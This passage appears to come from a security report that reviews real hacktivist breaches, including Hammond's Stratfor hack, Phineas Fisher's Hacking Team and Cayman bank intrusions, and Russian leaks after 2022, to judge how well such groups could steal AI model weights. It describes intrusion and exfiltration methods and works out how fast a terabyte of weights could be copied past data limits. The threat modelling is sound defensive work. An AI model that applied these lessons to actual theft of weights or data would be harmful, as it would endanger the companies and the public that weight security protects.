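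Hammond also revealed too much about himself. Under several aliases, he told Monsegur or others in the chat rooms that he had been in federal prison, was on probation and had been arrested at the 2004 Republican convention in New York. He also said that friends had been arrested at a protest in St Louis and that he took food from dumpsters. Very few activists could have matched all these details. The details could be linked across his aliases because he answered to more than one. On 26 December, Monsegur called him both "sup_g" and "anarchaos" in the same conversation, and he replied.

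Technical precautions could not make up for this. Hammond used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, but once agents had his address, they could watch the house and monitor the connections from its wireless router. They found that a single Apple computer was using Tor, and Hammond had already discussed his MacBook with Monsegur. When they arrested him, the laptop was open and still logged into the network of Panda Security, a security company. Kretsinger had used a commercial proxy service, which failed to protect his identity.

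The hackers also kept evidence. Monsegur persuaded LulzSec members to send him logs of their past break-ins, and police later found matching copies on their computers, which tied the online names to real people. Hammond's hard drive contained files from scores of attacks, including many that investigators had not known about.

The hackers were more careful with some secrets. After Stratfor, Hammond used a zero-day in Plesk, a program for managing websites, and refused to share it with Monsegur, who repeatedly asked for it. Prosecutors confirmed that Monsegur had tried and failed to learn how a flaw in a particular application worked, probably the Plesk flaw. The prosecutors' list of convictions also omits AVUnit and hyrriiya, who kept no chat logs. The omissions don't prove that either escaped for good, but Monsegur, as an informant, could only pass on what others told him.

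In January 2012 O'Cearrbhail broke into an Irish officer's personal email account, to which the officer had forwarded work messages. He found the access details for a conference call about the investigation of Anonymous and secretly recorded the call. The FBI still arrested Hammond seven weeks later.

A group trying to steal model weights could reduce these risks by admitting only people its members already knew and telling each one as little as possible. But it would lose much of the help that made AntiSec effective. A stranger supplied the way into Stratfor, Monsegur provided storage, and other members sorted the emails and publicised them. A closed group would have to find these skills and resources among a few trusted people, and keep those people working for weeks or months without the public attention that LulzSec enjoyed almost from the start.

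## Phineas Fisher's breaches of Gamma Group and Hacking Team

A hacker who works alone has no partners who could turn informant, but also nobody to supply missing skills. The best-known example is Phineas Fisher, an unidentified hacker who claimed responsibility for five breaches between 2014 and 2016, though more than one person may have used the name. Two of the victims, Gamma Group and Hacking Team, sold governments spyware, software that secretly monitors a phone or computer. The Hacking Team breach is the strongest evidence that a politically motivated hacker can choose a difficult target, prepare for weeks and stay hidden until they have the data they wanted. Most of the technical detail comes from the attacker, although Italian court documents confirm the outline.

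### The Gamma leak of 2014

Gamma, a British-German company, sold spyware called FinFisher. In August 2014 a parody Twitter account, @GammaGroupPR, announced that someone had hacked the company, and about 40 gigabytes of its files appeared online. A user called PhineasFisher claimed responsibility on Reddit. IBTimes UK's *Who hacked Hacking Team?* (2015) quotes the user as saying the break-in had happened only a couple of days earlier. That would mean the operation was quick, but the hacker's statement is the only evidence for the timing.

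The files were almost certainly genuine. According to ProPublica's *Leaked Docs Show Spyware Used to Snoop on U.S. Computers*, they included software code, internal memos, user guides and a price list with one licence at almost $4 million. Gamma did not comment, but some documents contained hidden data linked to its employees' email addresses, and several dates matched known events, such as the hacking of a Bahraini activist.

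The most damaging files concerned Bahrain. The Intercept's *Leaked Files* (2014) reports that they showed the company helping Bahrain install spyware on 77 computers between 2010 and 2012. The targets included human rights lawyers and an opposition leader who later went to prison for life. FinFisher had previously denied selling to Bahrain and suggested the copies researchers found were stolen or meant for demonstrations. But the leak contained long exchanges in which Bahraini users complained to customer support about "losing targets daily". A Bahraini government spokesman still denied any connection.

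Phineas Fisher published a guide to the breach. Motherboard, a technology news site, describes the guide as an attempt to demystify hacking and inspire others. The hacker then stayed silent for almost a year. Hacking Team was FinFisher's main competitor, so it had nearly a year's warning that somebody was attacking companies like it.

### Choosing a way in

Hacking Team, based in Milan, sold its Remote Control System to police and intelligence agencies. In April 2016, nine months after the company's files appeared online, Phineas Fisher published a second guide, this time in Spanish, that combined a technical account with a political manifesto.

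The hacker began by studying the company through public sources and its internet-facing systems, according to iTnews' *How a lone hacker cracked Hacking Team*. Phishing seemed unwise because Hacking Team helped governments phish their opponents, so its staff would probably recognise an attempt. ITPro's *Anatomy of a hack* lists the few remaining targets as the software behind the company's website, its email software and some embedded devices. An embedded device is a special-purpose computer, such as a firewall or spam filter, that runs its maker's built-in software.

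Phineas Fisher chose one of these devices and spent two weeks reverse-engineering its software to find a flaw that gave full control. The guide calls the flaw a zero-day. They then spent about a week writing and testing tools, mainly because a crash might lead an employee to investigate. They also prepared a version of the device's firmware with a backdoor, so they would need to exploit the flaw only once.

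LulzSec could move on to another target if a website was secure, but Phineas Fisher wanted to breach Hacking Team specifically and worked for about three weeks, with no guarantee of success, before getting any data.

### Six weeks inside

Italian investigators later reconstructed the main dates. Motherboard's *Hacking Team Hacker Phineas Fisher Has Gotten Away With It* took them from sealed court documents.

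| Date in 2015 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May | The attacker breaks in |
| 6 June | The attacker reaches two administrators' computers and copies 290 gigabytes |
| 21 June | The attacker gains access to the source code on the development network |
| 4 July | The attacker copies the source code |
| 5 July | The attacker publishes about 400 gigabytes through the company's own Twitter account |

The intrusion therefore lasted 44 days, which is consistent with the six weeks in the hacker's account and long enough to count as sustained. Hacking Team seems to have had no outside warning, whereas the FBI had told Stratfor about its intruders.

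Once inside, the hacker found unsecured backups. Naked Security's *How Hacking Team got hacked* explains that a backup of the email server contained an administrator's password that still worked. The hacker used it to reach the system that managed the company's Windows network, and from there got every user's password. Before going further, the hacker downloaded the company's email, because each new step risked discovery and they did not want to leave with nothing.

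The source code was harder to reach because the company kept it on a separate network. Phineas Fisher spied on the system administrators, who usually have the widest access, and recorded what one of them typed. According to Motherboard's report on the guide, the passwords stolen this way gave the hacker access to the code. According to the court documents, someone had installed a "bridge" between the development and sales networks. Former staff said the administrators wanted it to avoid walking to another floor. One former employee thought the hacker would never have reached the code without it.

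An AI company that keeps its weights on an isolated network could make the same mistake. Isolation protects the weights only if nobody builds a convenient way around it, and administrators are the most likely to want one.

If the hacker really copied 290 gigabytes in one day, a terabyte of model weights would have taken about three and a half days at the same speed. Even with a limit of one megabyte per second, the hacker could have copied them well within a 44-day stay. So a limit on outgoing data would not have been enough at Hacking Team, where nobody was watching closely, because such a limit has to be combined with monitoring that somebody acts on.

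Phineas Fisher said the work took 100 hours. Motherboard took this to mean the time spent moving around the network and collecting data, while Naked Security applied it to the whole process. The narrower reading is more plausible, because two weeks of full-time work on the device would have taken most of the 100 hours before the break-in. Over 44 days, 100 hours is a little more than two hours a day, which someone with an ordinary job could manage.

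### How difficult the target was

When the guide came out, Motherboard warned that nobody could verify all of it, since neither the company nor the Italian authorities had disclosed anything. Court documents later supported the hacker's account of how long the intrusion lasted, the targeting of administrators and the order of the thefts. But they give a less flattering account of how the hacker got in, which was through an out-of-date firewall and virtual private network (VPN) system. A VPN lets staff connect from outside the office.

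Both descriptions could be true, because an old device can contain a flaw that its maker never found. But the hack would be less impressive if a later version had already fixed the flaw. Either way, the company could have prevented the break-in by shutting down the old firewall. Its administrators had left it running after installing a newer one, and a former employee said only one person still used it.

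Former employees blamed the founder and chief executive, David Vincenzetti, for refusing to update software. They may have had grudges, but managers who spoke to investigators gave a similar account. Daniele Milan, who ran operations, said nobody had the job of updating software and the company feared too much security would slow development. One former employee said an administrator had been playing video games at work and missed the intrusion for weeks.

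Hacking Team was an easier target than its business suggested. It exposed few systems to the internet, which made getting in difficult, but its defences beyond that point were poor. Finding the first flaw probably took uncommon skill, which would put Phineas Fisher well above the amateur at the bottom of RAND's scale. Most of the later work needed only freely available tools and features of the company's own systems, and depended more on patience and good judgement about what to take first. Breaching a company with working monitoring and a properly isolated network would have required rare skill more than once.

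### The search for the attacker

On 6 July, the Twitter account from the Gamma leak hinted at responsibility for the Hacking Team breach, posting "gamma and HT down, a few more to go". IBTimes UK did not consider this a confession and quoted an unnamed hacker who speculated that a more organised group was responsible. Phineas Fisher later gave Motherboard unpublished details about how they had paid for servers, and these matched the court documents. The person using the name was therefore almost certainly involved, but may have had help.

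Investigators described the attackers as an "organization" that was fanatical about avoiding identification. De Tomas Colatin, in *The Hacking Team Hack (2015)*, a summary for an online guide to international cyber law, concluded that the investigation had not established whether one hacker or an organisation was responsible. Some people suspect a state was behind the breach, in which case it reveals much less about what hacktivists can do. But the judge found that the motives were "certainly political and ideological", and nothing in the published accounts of the breach required a state's resources.

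Vincenzetti blamed the attack on five former employees, a theory the judge called completely groundless. She also found that, the day after the attack, somebody inside Hacking Team had connected to the network of a company run by one of the five, apparently to create false evidence against him.

The payments produced another false lead. Phineas Fisher had rented servers with bitcoin, a digital currency whose transactions are fairly easy to trace. Investigators traced the payments to an American, Jon Davachi. In *Italian Prosecutor Makes Request to Close Hacking Team Investigation*, Davachi told Motherboard that the FBI had searched his home and taken his computers, and that he had never heard of Hacking Team. Phineas Fisher later said they had stolen Davachi's bitcoin by breaking into a website that sold prepaid cards. The site's founder could not confirm a breach but thought one would explain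 what had happened. According to the court documents, the hacker escaped mainly because they had used other people's money.

The Milan prosecutor asked to close the case in December 2017. The Associated Press's *Italian prosecutors seek to shelve Hacking Team breach case* (2017) mentions an Italian newspaper's unsourced report that the prosecutors had not received important evidence from the United States. A judge agreed to close the case in July 2018.

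In May 2016 Phineas Fisher claimed a breach of a Catalan police union, which exposed the personal data of more than 5,000 officers. Spanish police arrested three people in Salamanca and Barcelona in January 2017, and a fourth turned himself in the following month. Associated Press' *Spain* (2017) reports that the four were information technology engineers and that, according to police, a mistake had exposed them despite their use of Tor. A police spokesman said no evidence linked them to the breaches of Gamma or Hacking Team, but he did not rule out a connection.

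Somebody using Phineas Fisher's email address said the hacker was still free and had nothing to do with the four people arrested. An activist who had been in touch with the hacker told Motherboard that one of the four was the real Phineas Fisher. The hacker's reappearance in 2019 makes the activist's claim less likely but doesn't rule it out. It is unclear whether the Spanish case led to a conviction.

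Working alone or with very few people probably helped Phineas Fisher avoid arrest, since it reduced the risk of an informant like Sabu. The hacker talked to journalists and posted on Twitter, but mostly after a breach was over. Even so, Mustafa Al-Bassam, formerly Tflow of LulzSec, thought in 2017 that the hacker might have been too vocal and given something away.

A lone hacker also has limits. Phineas Fisher told Motherboard, "I don't want to be the lone hacker fighting the system", and later took a break because of stress. One person working in their free time may be able to breach a badly defended company like Hacking Team, but a thief who has to defeat several separate defences would need either much more time or a wider range of skills than most individuals have.

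### Consequences of publishing the files

The leak achieved much of its political purpose. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that had studied Hacking Team's spyware for years, said the documents confirmed its findings about sales to repressive governments, including Ethiopia and Sudan. Hacking Team had told a UN investigation that it had no business relationship with Sudan.

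Hacking Team survived the breach at first. In April 2016 Italy withdrew the company's general licence to export spyware, so it needed special permission for sales outside Europe. Vincenzetti eventually declared the company dead, and Motherboard's *Hacking Team Founder* judged that the breach had caused its failure.

The files also contained exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. One of them used a zero-day in Adobe Flash Player, a browser add-on for video and animation. *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits* (Patricia, 2015), a post for the security company F-Secure, recorded a rise in Flash attacks from 6 July, the day after the leak. Criminals had added the exploit to six exploit kits, packages that infect the computers of people who visit a web page. Adobe released a fix on 8 July, and the attacks began to decline about two days later. A second wave followed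 when criminals added an exploit for another Flash flaw from the same leak.

These attacks harmed people who had nothing to do with Hacking Team. Trend Micro's *Hackers-for-Hire Hacked, Exploit Kits Get Updated with Leaked Zero-Day* found that one kit was spreading CryptoWall 3.0, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. The security company Malwarebytes, quoted by Security Affairs, called this one of the fastest documented cases of criminals adopting an exploit and thought Hacking Team's detailed instructions might be the reason. Trend Micro's *The Hacking Team Leak, Zero-Days, Patches, and More Zero-Days* (2015) reports that by 20 July researchers had found five zero-days in the files: three for Flash, one for Internet Explorer and one for Windows.

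Spies used the material too. In *The Italian Connection*, Moran and Koehl (2015) found several espionage groups, believed to be in China, using two of the Flash exploits. An unknown supplier had built tools for producing attacks with the exploits and shared those tools among the groups. Years later, Kaspersky's *Malware delivery through UEFI bootkit with MosaicRegressor* described an espionage campaign that had adapted Hacking Team's code for hiding in a computer's firmware, the software that starts the machine. Malware hidden there survives reinstalling the operating system.

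Four days after the leak, Dissent (2015), in *Hacking Team claims terrorists can now use its tools*, reported a warning from Hacking Team's spokesman that terrorists and extortionists could now use the company's technology if they had the technical ability. Dissent responded that the company should have protected its files better, and asked whether foreign governments might already have stolen them without anyone noticing.

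Phineas Fisher expressed no regret and argued that the real danger came from government hacking tools that were still secret. This argument has some merit, since Trend Micro linked one of the Flash flaws to attacks in Korea and Japan on 1 July, before the leak, and Adobe could fix the flaws only once it knew about them. But the hacker could have reported the flaws to the software makers and published the emails without the working exploits, and the documents about Sudan would have been just as embarrassing.

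Anyone deciding whether to publish a stolen AI model would face a similar choice, but leaked weights have no equivalent of Adobe's fix. Software makers could repair only the flaws that people used the model to find. The Hacking Team leak also suggests that misuse starts sooner when material is easy to use. Criminals took a day to start using an exploit that came with instructions, whereas the first known attack using the firmware code came years later.

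### The bank theft and the offer to other hackers

Phineas Fisher reappeared in November 2019 with a third major claim, the robbery of the Isle of Man branch of Cayman National, an offshore banking group. Motherboard's *Phineas Fisher Offers $100,000 Bounty for Hacks Against Banks and Oil Companies* reports that the hacker claimed to have stolen "a few hundred thousand" dollars and given the money away. They also passed the bank's files to the leak site Distributed Denial of Secrets, which published 640,000 emails.

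This time, CIO could compare the hacker's account with a report by PwC, the accounting and consulting firm that the bank had called in. The report provides a partial check, although the hacker leaked it. The intruder was in the network for five months before attempting the first of ten transfers in January 2016. Some went through, totaling several hundred thousand pounds, and others failed because of a wrong bank code. The bank confirmed a data breach to Motherboard, in *Offshore Bank Targeted By Phineas Fisher Confirms it Was Hacked*, but said it had found no evidence of financial loss.

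PwC and Phineas Fisher gave different accounts of how the hacker got in. PwC found a phishing email from August 2015 that carried malware anyone could buy, but it could not tell whether the malware was directly related to the theft. Phineas Fisher claimed to have reused the exploit from the Hacking Team breach. As with Hacking Team, the hacker's version was the more technically impressive one, which is a reason for some caution about it.

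The hacker showed patience. They wrote that PwC had removed some of their access but missed a backup, which they used to read the investigators' emails. They were less selective about the target. They searched the internet for vulnerable devices and picked this bank from the results because they liked the name "Cayman". They admitted that robbing any available bank was much easier than robbing a specific one.

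Phineas Fisher also offered other hacktivists up to $100,000 in cryptocurrency, to be funded by other undisclosed thefts, for politically motivated hacks that exposed documents of public interest. The suggested targets included the Israeli spyware company NSO Group, the oil company Halliburton, and mining and livestock companies in South America. Axios' *Hacker offers $100,000 for leaks of corporate secrets* (2019) described the offer as a possible remedy for the decline of hacktivism, which it attributed to skilled hackers turning to theft and ransom.

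A reward on this scale could pay for months of a skilled person's time, or tempt an employee who does not share the cause. But whoever pays it has to deal with strangers, one of whom may be working for the police, a risk that Phineas Fisher had mostly avoided.

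## Hack-and-leak operations against Russian organizations since 2022

Phineas Fisher offered other hackers money to commit politically motivated theft, but far more people joined in without pay after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Freddy Martinez, an adviser to the leak site Distributed Denial of Secrets (DDoSecrets), told McLaughlin (2022) about an online call to hack Russian targets or leak their data. Two days into the war, Ukraine's government invited volunteers to join what it called the IT Army. Its Telegram channel soon had 290,000 followers, according to Fortune (2022).

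The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of what volunteer hackers can do, because thousands of people set out to attack Russia at the same time, with public encouragement and little risk of arrest. If hacktivists could easily move from flooding websites to stealing data, many of them would have done so in 2022.

### What most of the volunteers did

In *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022) measured the low-skilled part of this activity from January to June 2022. They collected data on about 358,000 defacements that hackers reported to public archives and 1.7 million denial-of-service attacks that decoy servers detected. They also read 1,764 posts on the website Hack Forums and 441 announcements in the IT Army's channel.

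On the day of the invasion, defacers altered 209 Russian websites, up from almost none. These made up about 14% of all defacements worldwide that day, and one person was responsible for 178 of the 209. Denial-of-service attacks followed about a week later and peaked at 1,137 Russian victims in a day. Both kinds of attack fell again within weeks. From April to June, the number of Russian defacements was no longer statistically different from the level before the war, and denial-of-service attacks were only slightly more common than before it.

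Few of the defacers seemed to care much about the war. Of 5,899 defacements of Russian and Ukrainian sites, 286 carried a message supporting Ukraine and 103 supported Russia. Almost half were done for fun or reputation, such as those that displayed a hacker's signature.

The IT Army's followers also lost interest. On 9 March the channel published material for attacking Russia's payment system. The post had 240,000 views, but only 197 people replied. Replies don't show how many people took part in attacks, but by May and June such posts were getting about a quarter as much response. Of the 3,845 targets the channel named, about 31% of the internet addresses appeared in the researchers' denial-of-service data. Only 1.5% of all the targets matched a defacement, and never on the day the channel named them.

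Vu and colleagues also interviewed two defacers, one of whom said, "I join fast and leave fast". Even in this war, fear of arrest was one reason one of them stopped.

The pattern was similar in the Israel-Hamas war. *Yet Another Diminishing Spark*, by Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, counted 1,791 defacements of Israeli websites by 439 people between August 2023 and January 2024, nearly all after the Hamas attack of 7 October. Three weeks after the attack, only about five defacers were still active.

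Neither study measured theft. Vu and colleagues excluded leaks because they were too few and their effects too varied to compare, and they warned against confusing the defacers with committed hacktivists. Their results are therefore not evidence that the people stealing Russian data got bored. The results do show that a very large crowd of willing attackers produced mostly brief and trivial attacks, and most of them did not become more capable just because they had a cause and a list of targets.

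### The archive of stolen data

Some hackers stole data, and much of it went to DDoSecrets, the site that had published Phineas Fisher's bank files. The journalist Emma Best and an anonymous partner founded the site in 2018. Its members review data that others send them and do not hack anyone themselves. They distribute the data through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to each other.

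The Intercept (2022), whose reporter advises DDoSecrets, listed the data the site had published in the first eight weeks of the war. The data came from 30 Russian and two Belarusian organisations and totalled about 7.2 terabytes. The median haul was roughly 150 gigabytes, and thirteen were larger than the 200 gigabytes that AntiSec took from Stratfor. By July, the site had published 58 Russian datasets and received more than 12 million documents, according to The Record's *How DDoSecrets built the go-to home for Russian leaks*.

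These figures count victims. The number of hackers is unknown because most of them sent their files anonymously. The group Network Battalion 65 and someone calling themselves DepaixPorteur together account for six of the 30 Russian victims. A few dozen people could plausibly have carried out all the thefts on the list. At least one theft may have begun before the invasion, since DDoSecrets published 200 gigabytes of email from Tetraedr, a Belarusian weapons manufacturer, only two days after Russia invaded.

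Many of the hackers called themselves Anonymous, a name anyone can use. The largest of their leaks was 817 gigabytes from Roskomnadzor, Russia's media regulator. The Intercept traced the files to the agency's regional branch in Bashkortostan, which was probably an easier target than the headquarters, although *Anonymous hacks into Russia's top censorship agency to reveal the truth* (Chirinos, 2022) described a breach of the whole agency. Journalists at Meduza, an independent Russian news site, used the files to show that Roskomnadzor had been monitoring the internet for "antimilitarism" since at least 2020.

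Other people acting as Anonymous destroyed data that they could have stolen. Fortune (2022) reported that Jeremiah Fowler, co-founder of Security Discovery, examined 100 Russian databases and found that 92 had been compromised. In most of the files he reviewed, a script had deleted the contents and left names such as "stop war". Fowler concluded that Anonymous was telling the truth about its attacks. But using a script to wipe whatever it can open takes much less work than finding and copying valuable files.

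DDoSecrets solved the storage and sorting problems that AntiSec had faced with Stratfor's emails, so in 2022 a hacker could hand over hundreds of gigabytes and leave the rest of the work to others. The site published on this scale with an annual budget of about $24,000, according to The Record. The Intercept built tools to make the files searchable and shared them with Russian-speaking reporters.

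Even so, journalists had more data than they could use, and Russian censorship kept the leaks from most of the people they concerned. Aric Toler of the investigative group Bellingcat said in The Record's *Pro-Ukraine hackers leak Russian data* that most large leaks contain a few interesting items for every hundred or thousand dull ones. A stolen AI model would not need this kind of sorting.

### Network Battalion 65 and the state broadcaster

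Network Battalion 65 (NB65) was a small group that formed as the war began to look inevitable. Its best-known victim was VGTRK, the state company that runs Russia's main television channels. Thalen, in *Hackers steal 900K emails from Russia's largest state-owned media corporation*, reported that the group took more than 900,000 emails (786 gigabytes) from around 250 inboxes. He examined the files and found messages dated from 2000 to March 2022. VGTRK did not answer his questions, so his examination is the best evidence that the emails were real.

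The newest emails show that NB65 still had access after the invasion began. The group announced on 25 March that the full archive would be ready soon. If it broke in after 24 February, it took at most about a month to find and copy two decades of company email. Neither Thalen nor The Intercept explains how NB65 got in, so the group's skill is hard to judge.

In April 2022 DDoSecrets also published 483 gigabytes that NB65 had taken from Mosekspertiza, a state-owned business services company, and 399 gigabytes from the travel agency Continent Express. With the VGTRK emails, the total is almost 1.7 terabytes, more than the reported size of Claude's weights. NB65 told The Washington Post that its members paid for their own infrastructure and worked on the attacks outside their jobs and family duties. So a few part-time volunteers can move and store a terabyte, at least when they take it from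 several victims and nobody stops the transfers.

NB65 also obtained a professional criminal tool for free through someone else's leak. On 27 February a Ukrainian researcher published the internal files of Conti, a Russian criminal gang that had declared its support for the war, including the source code of its ransomware. Security Affairs' *NB65 group targets Russia with a modified version of Conti's ransomware* reports that NB65 was using its own version against Russian organisations by the end of March. The new version wasn't especially stealthy, since 49 of 68 antivirus products recognised a sample. NB65 said it was not after ransoms and would donate any payment to Ukraine, according to WatchGuard's *Ransomware*.

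Some victims had made the group's work easy. In April it thanked a Russian bank, PSCB, for storing so many passwords in the Chrome browser. An intruder who controls an employee's computer can often read passwords stored this way without cracking or guessing them.

### The Belarusian Cyber Partisans

Most of the groups active in 2022 were new, but the Belarusian Cyber Partisans had existed for about a year and a half. They formed during the mass protests that followed President Alexander Lukashenko's disputed re-election in 2020. They were still claiming attacks in 2025, whereas LulzSec had an informant within weeks of forming.

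The members' backgrounds probably help to explain this. Their spokesperson, Yuliana Shemetovets, said in TRT World's *How I became the spokesperson for a secretive Belarusian 'hacktivist' group* that they had all worked in the IT industry. People who have built or run company systems know where passwords, backups and administrator accounts tend to be, which an intruder needs to know after the first break-in. The Record describes the members as mostly young technology specialists and activists, and reports that the group doubled in size during the war to 60 members. Cryptocurrency donations pay for their servers and tool development. Almost all of this information comes from the group itself, however, and Militaire Spectator, a Dutch military journal, notes that little is known about the group's background.

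The Partisans also had help from people who knew the Belarusian state from the inside. *Belarus's New Revolutionaries* (Gallagher, 2023) describes a police officer named Azarau, who says he witnessed fraud in the 2020 election. He left the force, fled to Poland and joined ByPol, an association of former Belarusian officers. ByPol's members, who were not hackers, helped the Partisans identify officers who had given unlawful orders. The Partisans then targeted those officers with leaks and shared data with ByPol in return. A former officer without a working password can still explain whose records matter, which saves hackers a great deal of time once they have access.

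The group obtained data in several of its operations. Euromaidan Press (2025) describes a 2023 leak of 40,000 appeals that people had sent to the Belarusian security service, the KGB. According to Shemetovets, the leak exposed dozens of recruited agents.

Its most famous attack was disruptive. On 24 January 2022, a month before the invasion, the group encrypted servers, databases and workstations at the Belarusian state railway, which was carrying Russian troops. It demanded the release of 50 political prisoners and an end to the Russian military presence. bne IntelliNews reported that the government met neither demand. The Partisans said they had forced train control in two cities into manual mode to slow traffic. According to Good Authority, the attack appeared to disrupt Russian transport. Shemetovets told VICE that some of the railway's computers ran Windows XP, a system from 2001, and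 that Lukashenko valued loyalty above competence.

### The attack on Aeroflot

On 28 July 2025 the computer systems of Aeroflot, Russia's state-owned airline, failed. A group called Silent Crow announced that it had attacked the airline together with the Cyber Partisans. The hackers said they had spent a year inside the company's network, "methodically developing access" (quoted in translation in Cyber Daily's *Russia's largest airline cancels dozens of flights following Ukrainian cyber attack*, 2025). They also claimed to have reached "Tier0", the core systems that control the accounts and machines in the rest of a network (Global Voices' *Belarusian hackers' attack on the IT infrastructure of Russia's main airline*, 2025).

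Aeroflot at first reported only IT problems. AP News' *Cyberattack on Russian airline Aeroflot* (2025) reports that Russian prosecutors then confirmed an attack. Their confirmation is stronger evidence than usual, because a victim's own government rarely has a reason to invent a successful attack by its enemies. But the prosecutors confirmed only part of what the hackers claimed.

| Statement | Evidence |
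|---|---|
| A cyberattack caused the outage | Russian prosecutors confirmed it |
| Aeroflot cancelled more than 100 flights | AP News reported it, and passengers saw the disruption |
| Aeroflot lost 259 million roubles (about $3 million) | Outside experts estimated it |
| The hackers were inside for about a year | Only the hackers' statement |
| They copied customer data, recordings of phone calls and data from staff surveillance | Only the hackers' statement |
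| They destroyed the airline's internal IT systems | Only the hackers' statement; the airline recovered quickly |

The loss estimate comes from Meduza (2025), which also reports that Aeroflot said it had restored its schedule by the following afternoon. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Major cyberattack on Aeroflot causes chaos at Russian airports* (2025) that the hackers had "completely compromised and destroyed" Aeroflot's infrastructure. The damage was serious but not total. The airline may have had good backups, or it may have flown for a while without some of its systems.

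The claim that the attackers spent a year inside Aeroflot's network is the most important one for judging what hacktivists can do. A year would be more than twice as long as the five-month Phineas Fisher intrusion at the Cayman bank, and about eight times as long as the one at Hacking Team. But the outage is not evidence of when the attackers got in. Hammond needed only nine days to get from one Stratfor database to full control, so a group that broke into Aeroflot in early July could perhaps have done the same damage. Logs or dated internal files from 2024 would be much better evidence of long-term access.

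It is also uncertain who carried out the operation. Meduza notes that the people behind Silent Crow are unidentified, and that the group had earlier claimed attacks on Russia's property registry and its largest telecommunications provider. The Partisans have a public spokesperson and a record going back to 2020, which makes the joint claim more credible but does not establish how the two groups divided the work or whether a third party gave them access.

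### Why Russian organisations were easier to rob

Weak defences helped the hackers considerably. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne said in Packet Storm's *Russia Hammered By Pro Ukrainian Hackers After Invasion* that a "lower tier of attacker" was hacking Russia on an unprecedented scale. The clearest example is Gazregion, a company that builds gas pipelines. Three separate sources broke into it within weeks of each other, and DDoSecrets published all three overlapping sets of files. Breaking in can't have been very difficult if three sources managed it independently. However, the archive contains only successful hacks, and nobody has counted the Russian organisations that kept the hackers out.

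The hackers could also choose among thousands of victims. DDoSecrets received files from a logging firm, an office complex and a small city's education department, which suggests that many hackers took whatever Russian data they could get.

The hackers also benefited because their own governments had little reason to stop them. Ukraine was asking volunteers to attack, and Russian police could not arrest people in Kyiv or Warsaw. Lee (2022) described the change in his title, *For first time in internet history Russia is fair game*. The Washington Post observed in May that the attacks seemed to be helping American goals, although Christopher Painter, formerly the top American diplomat on cyber issues, feared they could cause escalation or interfere with covert operations.

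Besides keeping members out of prison, a tolerant home government lets a group recruit openly, talk to the press and carry on after a mistake reveals a member's name. Members also have less reason to fear each other, because prosecutors who do not want to charge anyone cannot pressure a member into becoming an informant, as happened with Sabu. Tolerance probably helps most in long operations, which give the police more time to find someone.

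The response to DDoSecrets' leaks has depended heavily on whose data it published. In 2020 it published 270 gigabytes of American police data, known as BlueLeaks. It was then banned from social media, and an office of the US Department of Homeland Security called it "a criminal hacker group". Two years later it published a far larger amount of Russian data and became a respected source for newsrooms.

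Public sympathy also brought practical help that few people would give to a group whose cause they did not share. Supporters lent the IT Army access to cloud computers, and others donated to the Partisans or joined them. Journalists gave their time to work on the leaked files.

### Whether governments helped

There is good reason to suspect that state services helped some of these groups. Ukraine's government set up the IT Army, and Zhora, a senior official in its communications security service, told Fortune that one of the volunteers' jobs was to obtain intelligence for attacks on Russian military systems. *IT Army of Ukraine* (2022) describes intelligence work, including the search for new targets, that supported Ukraine's offensive operations online. Researchers cited by Packet Storm also suspected that hackers backed by Western governments were among those attacking Russia.

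A state could easily have hidden among so many anonymous volunteers. Guccifer 2.0, the supposed lone hacker who claimed in 2016 to have broken into the Democratic National Committee, turned out to be an invention of Russian military intelligence. DDoSecrets attached a warning to the Russian datasets about possible false identities, ulterior motives and altered files.

The groups deny it. NB65 told The Washington Post that it had no direction or assistance from officials in Ukraine or anywhere else. Shemetovets made a narrower denial, saying that the Partisans received no money or support from Western governments, but not mentioning Ukraine. In May 2025, New Eastern Europe (2025) reported that the Partisans and the IT Army were both willing to work closely together if the right opportunity arose. Less than three months later, the Partisans said they had attacked Aeroflot to help Ukrainians.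 The timing suggests that the two groups may have cooperated but doesn't prove it, and cooperation with the IT Army would not necessarily involve an intelligence service.

Denials are weak evidence, because a group with state help would also deny it. The victims' security is better evidence. Hackers don't need an intelligence service to breach a company that three of them can enter independently, or a bank that leaves its passwords in a browser, so volunteers could probably have carried out most of the 2022 leaks. The Aeroflot hack is harder to judge. If the hackers really stayed for a year inside a large company that is obviously important to the Russian state, they are more likely to have had help with access or with avoiding detection, though a capable group of IT professionals might have managed without it.

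### How an attack on an American AI company would differ

The Russian leaks consisted largely of email and office documents, which AI companies also have. A group like NB65 might well get into some of an AI company's mailboxes, but far fewer accounts have access to the model weights. Hackers who failed to get the weights would not have the thousands of other targets that hackers had in Russia.

Hacktivists who stole a model from an AI company would also have less public support. Many people dislike AI companies, but in 2022 governments, newspapers and much of the public in Western countries approved of hacking Russia. DDoSecrets restricts access to some datasets when it thinks the risk of abuse outweighs the benefit of publication, and it might well refuse to publish a model that anybody could misuse.

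Hackers in the United States or an allied country would not have official tolerance if they stole a frontier model. The FBI would treat the theft as a very serious crime, and the LulzSec arrests show how well British, Irish and American police can work together. But a pro-Russian group working from Moscow would be about as safe from the FBI as a Ukrainian volunteer is from the Russian police, provided that the Russian government approved of the attack or did not care.

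## GhostSec's move into ransomware

In 2023 GhostSec, a hacktivist group that grew out of Anonymous, went into business with a ransomware gang, whereas the Cyber Partisans paid for their servers with donations and NB65's members used their own money. Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key. They often steal the files as well, which gives a group that has mostly defaced and flooded websites a reason to learn how to take data. It is hard to establish how much GhostSec learned, because most of the evidence for its attacks comes from its own posts.

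### From Islamic State websites to Cuban ministries

Rapid7 traces GhostSec back to at least 2015 and two campaigns against Islamic State, #OpIsis and #OpParis, in which several hacktivist groups together took down thousands of the organisation's websites and social media accounts. GhostSec later joined campaigns concerning Lebanon, Myanmar, Colombia and other countries, and defaced Israeli websites with "Free Palestine" messages; nearly all of this activity, from 2015 onward, was disruption.

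Ghost Security Group, a separate organisation with almost the same name as GhostSec, works on counterterrorism and also targets websites that support Islamic State. According to Cisco Talos, the threat research team of the networking company Cisco, the organisation has complained on its blog that another hacking group mimics its identity. Paganini (2024), in *Watch out, GhostSec and Stourmous groups jointly conducting ransomware attacks*, states that GhostSec and Ghost Security Group are not linked.

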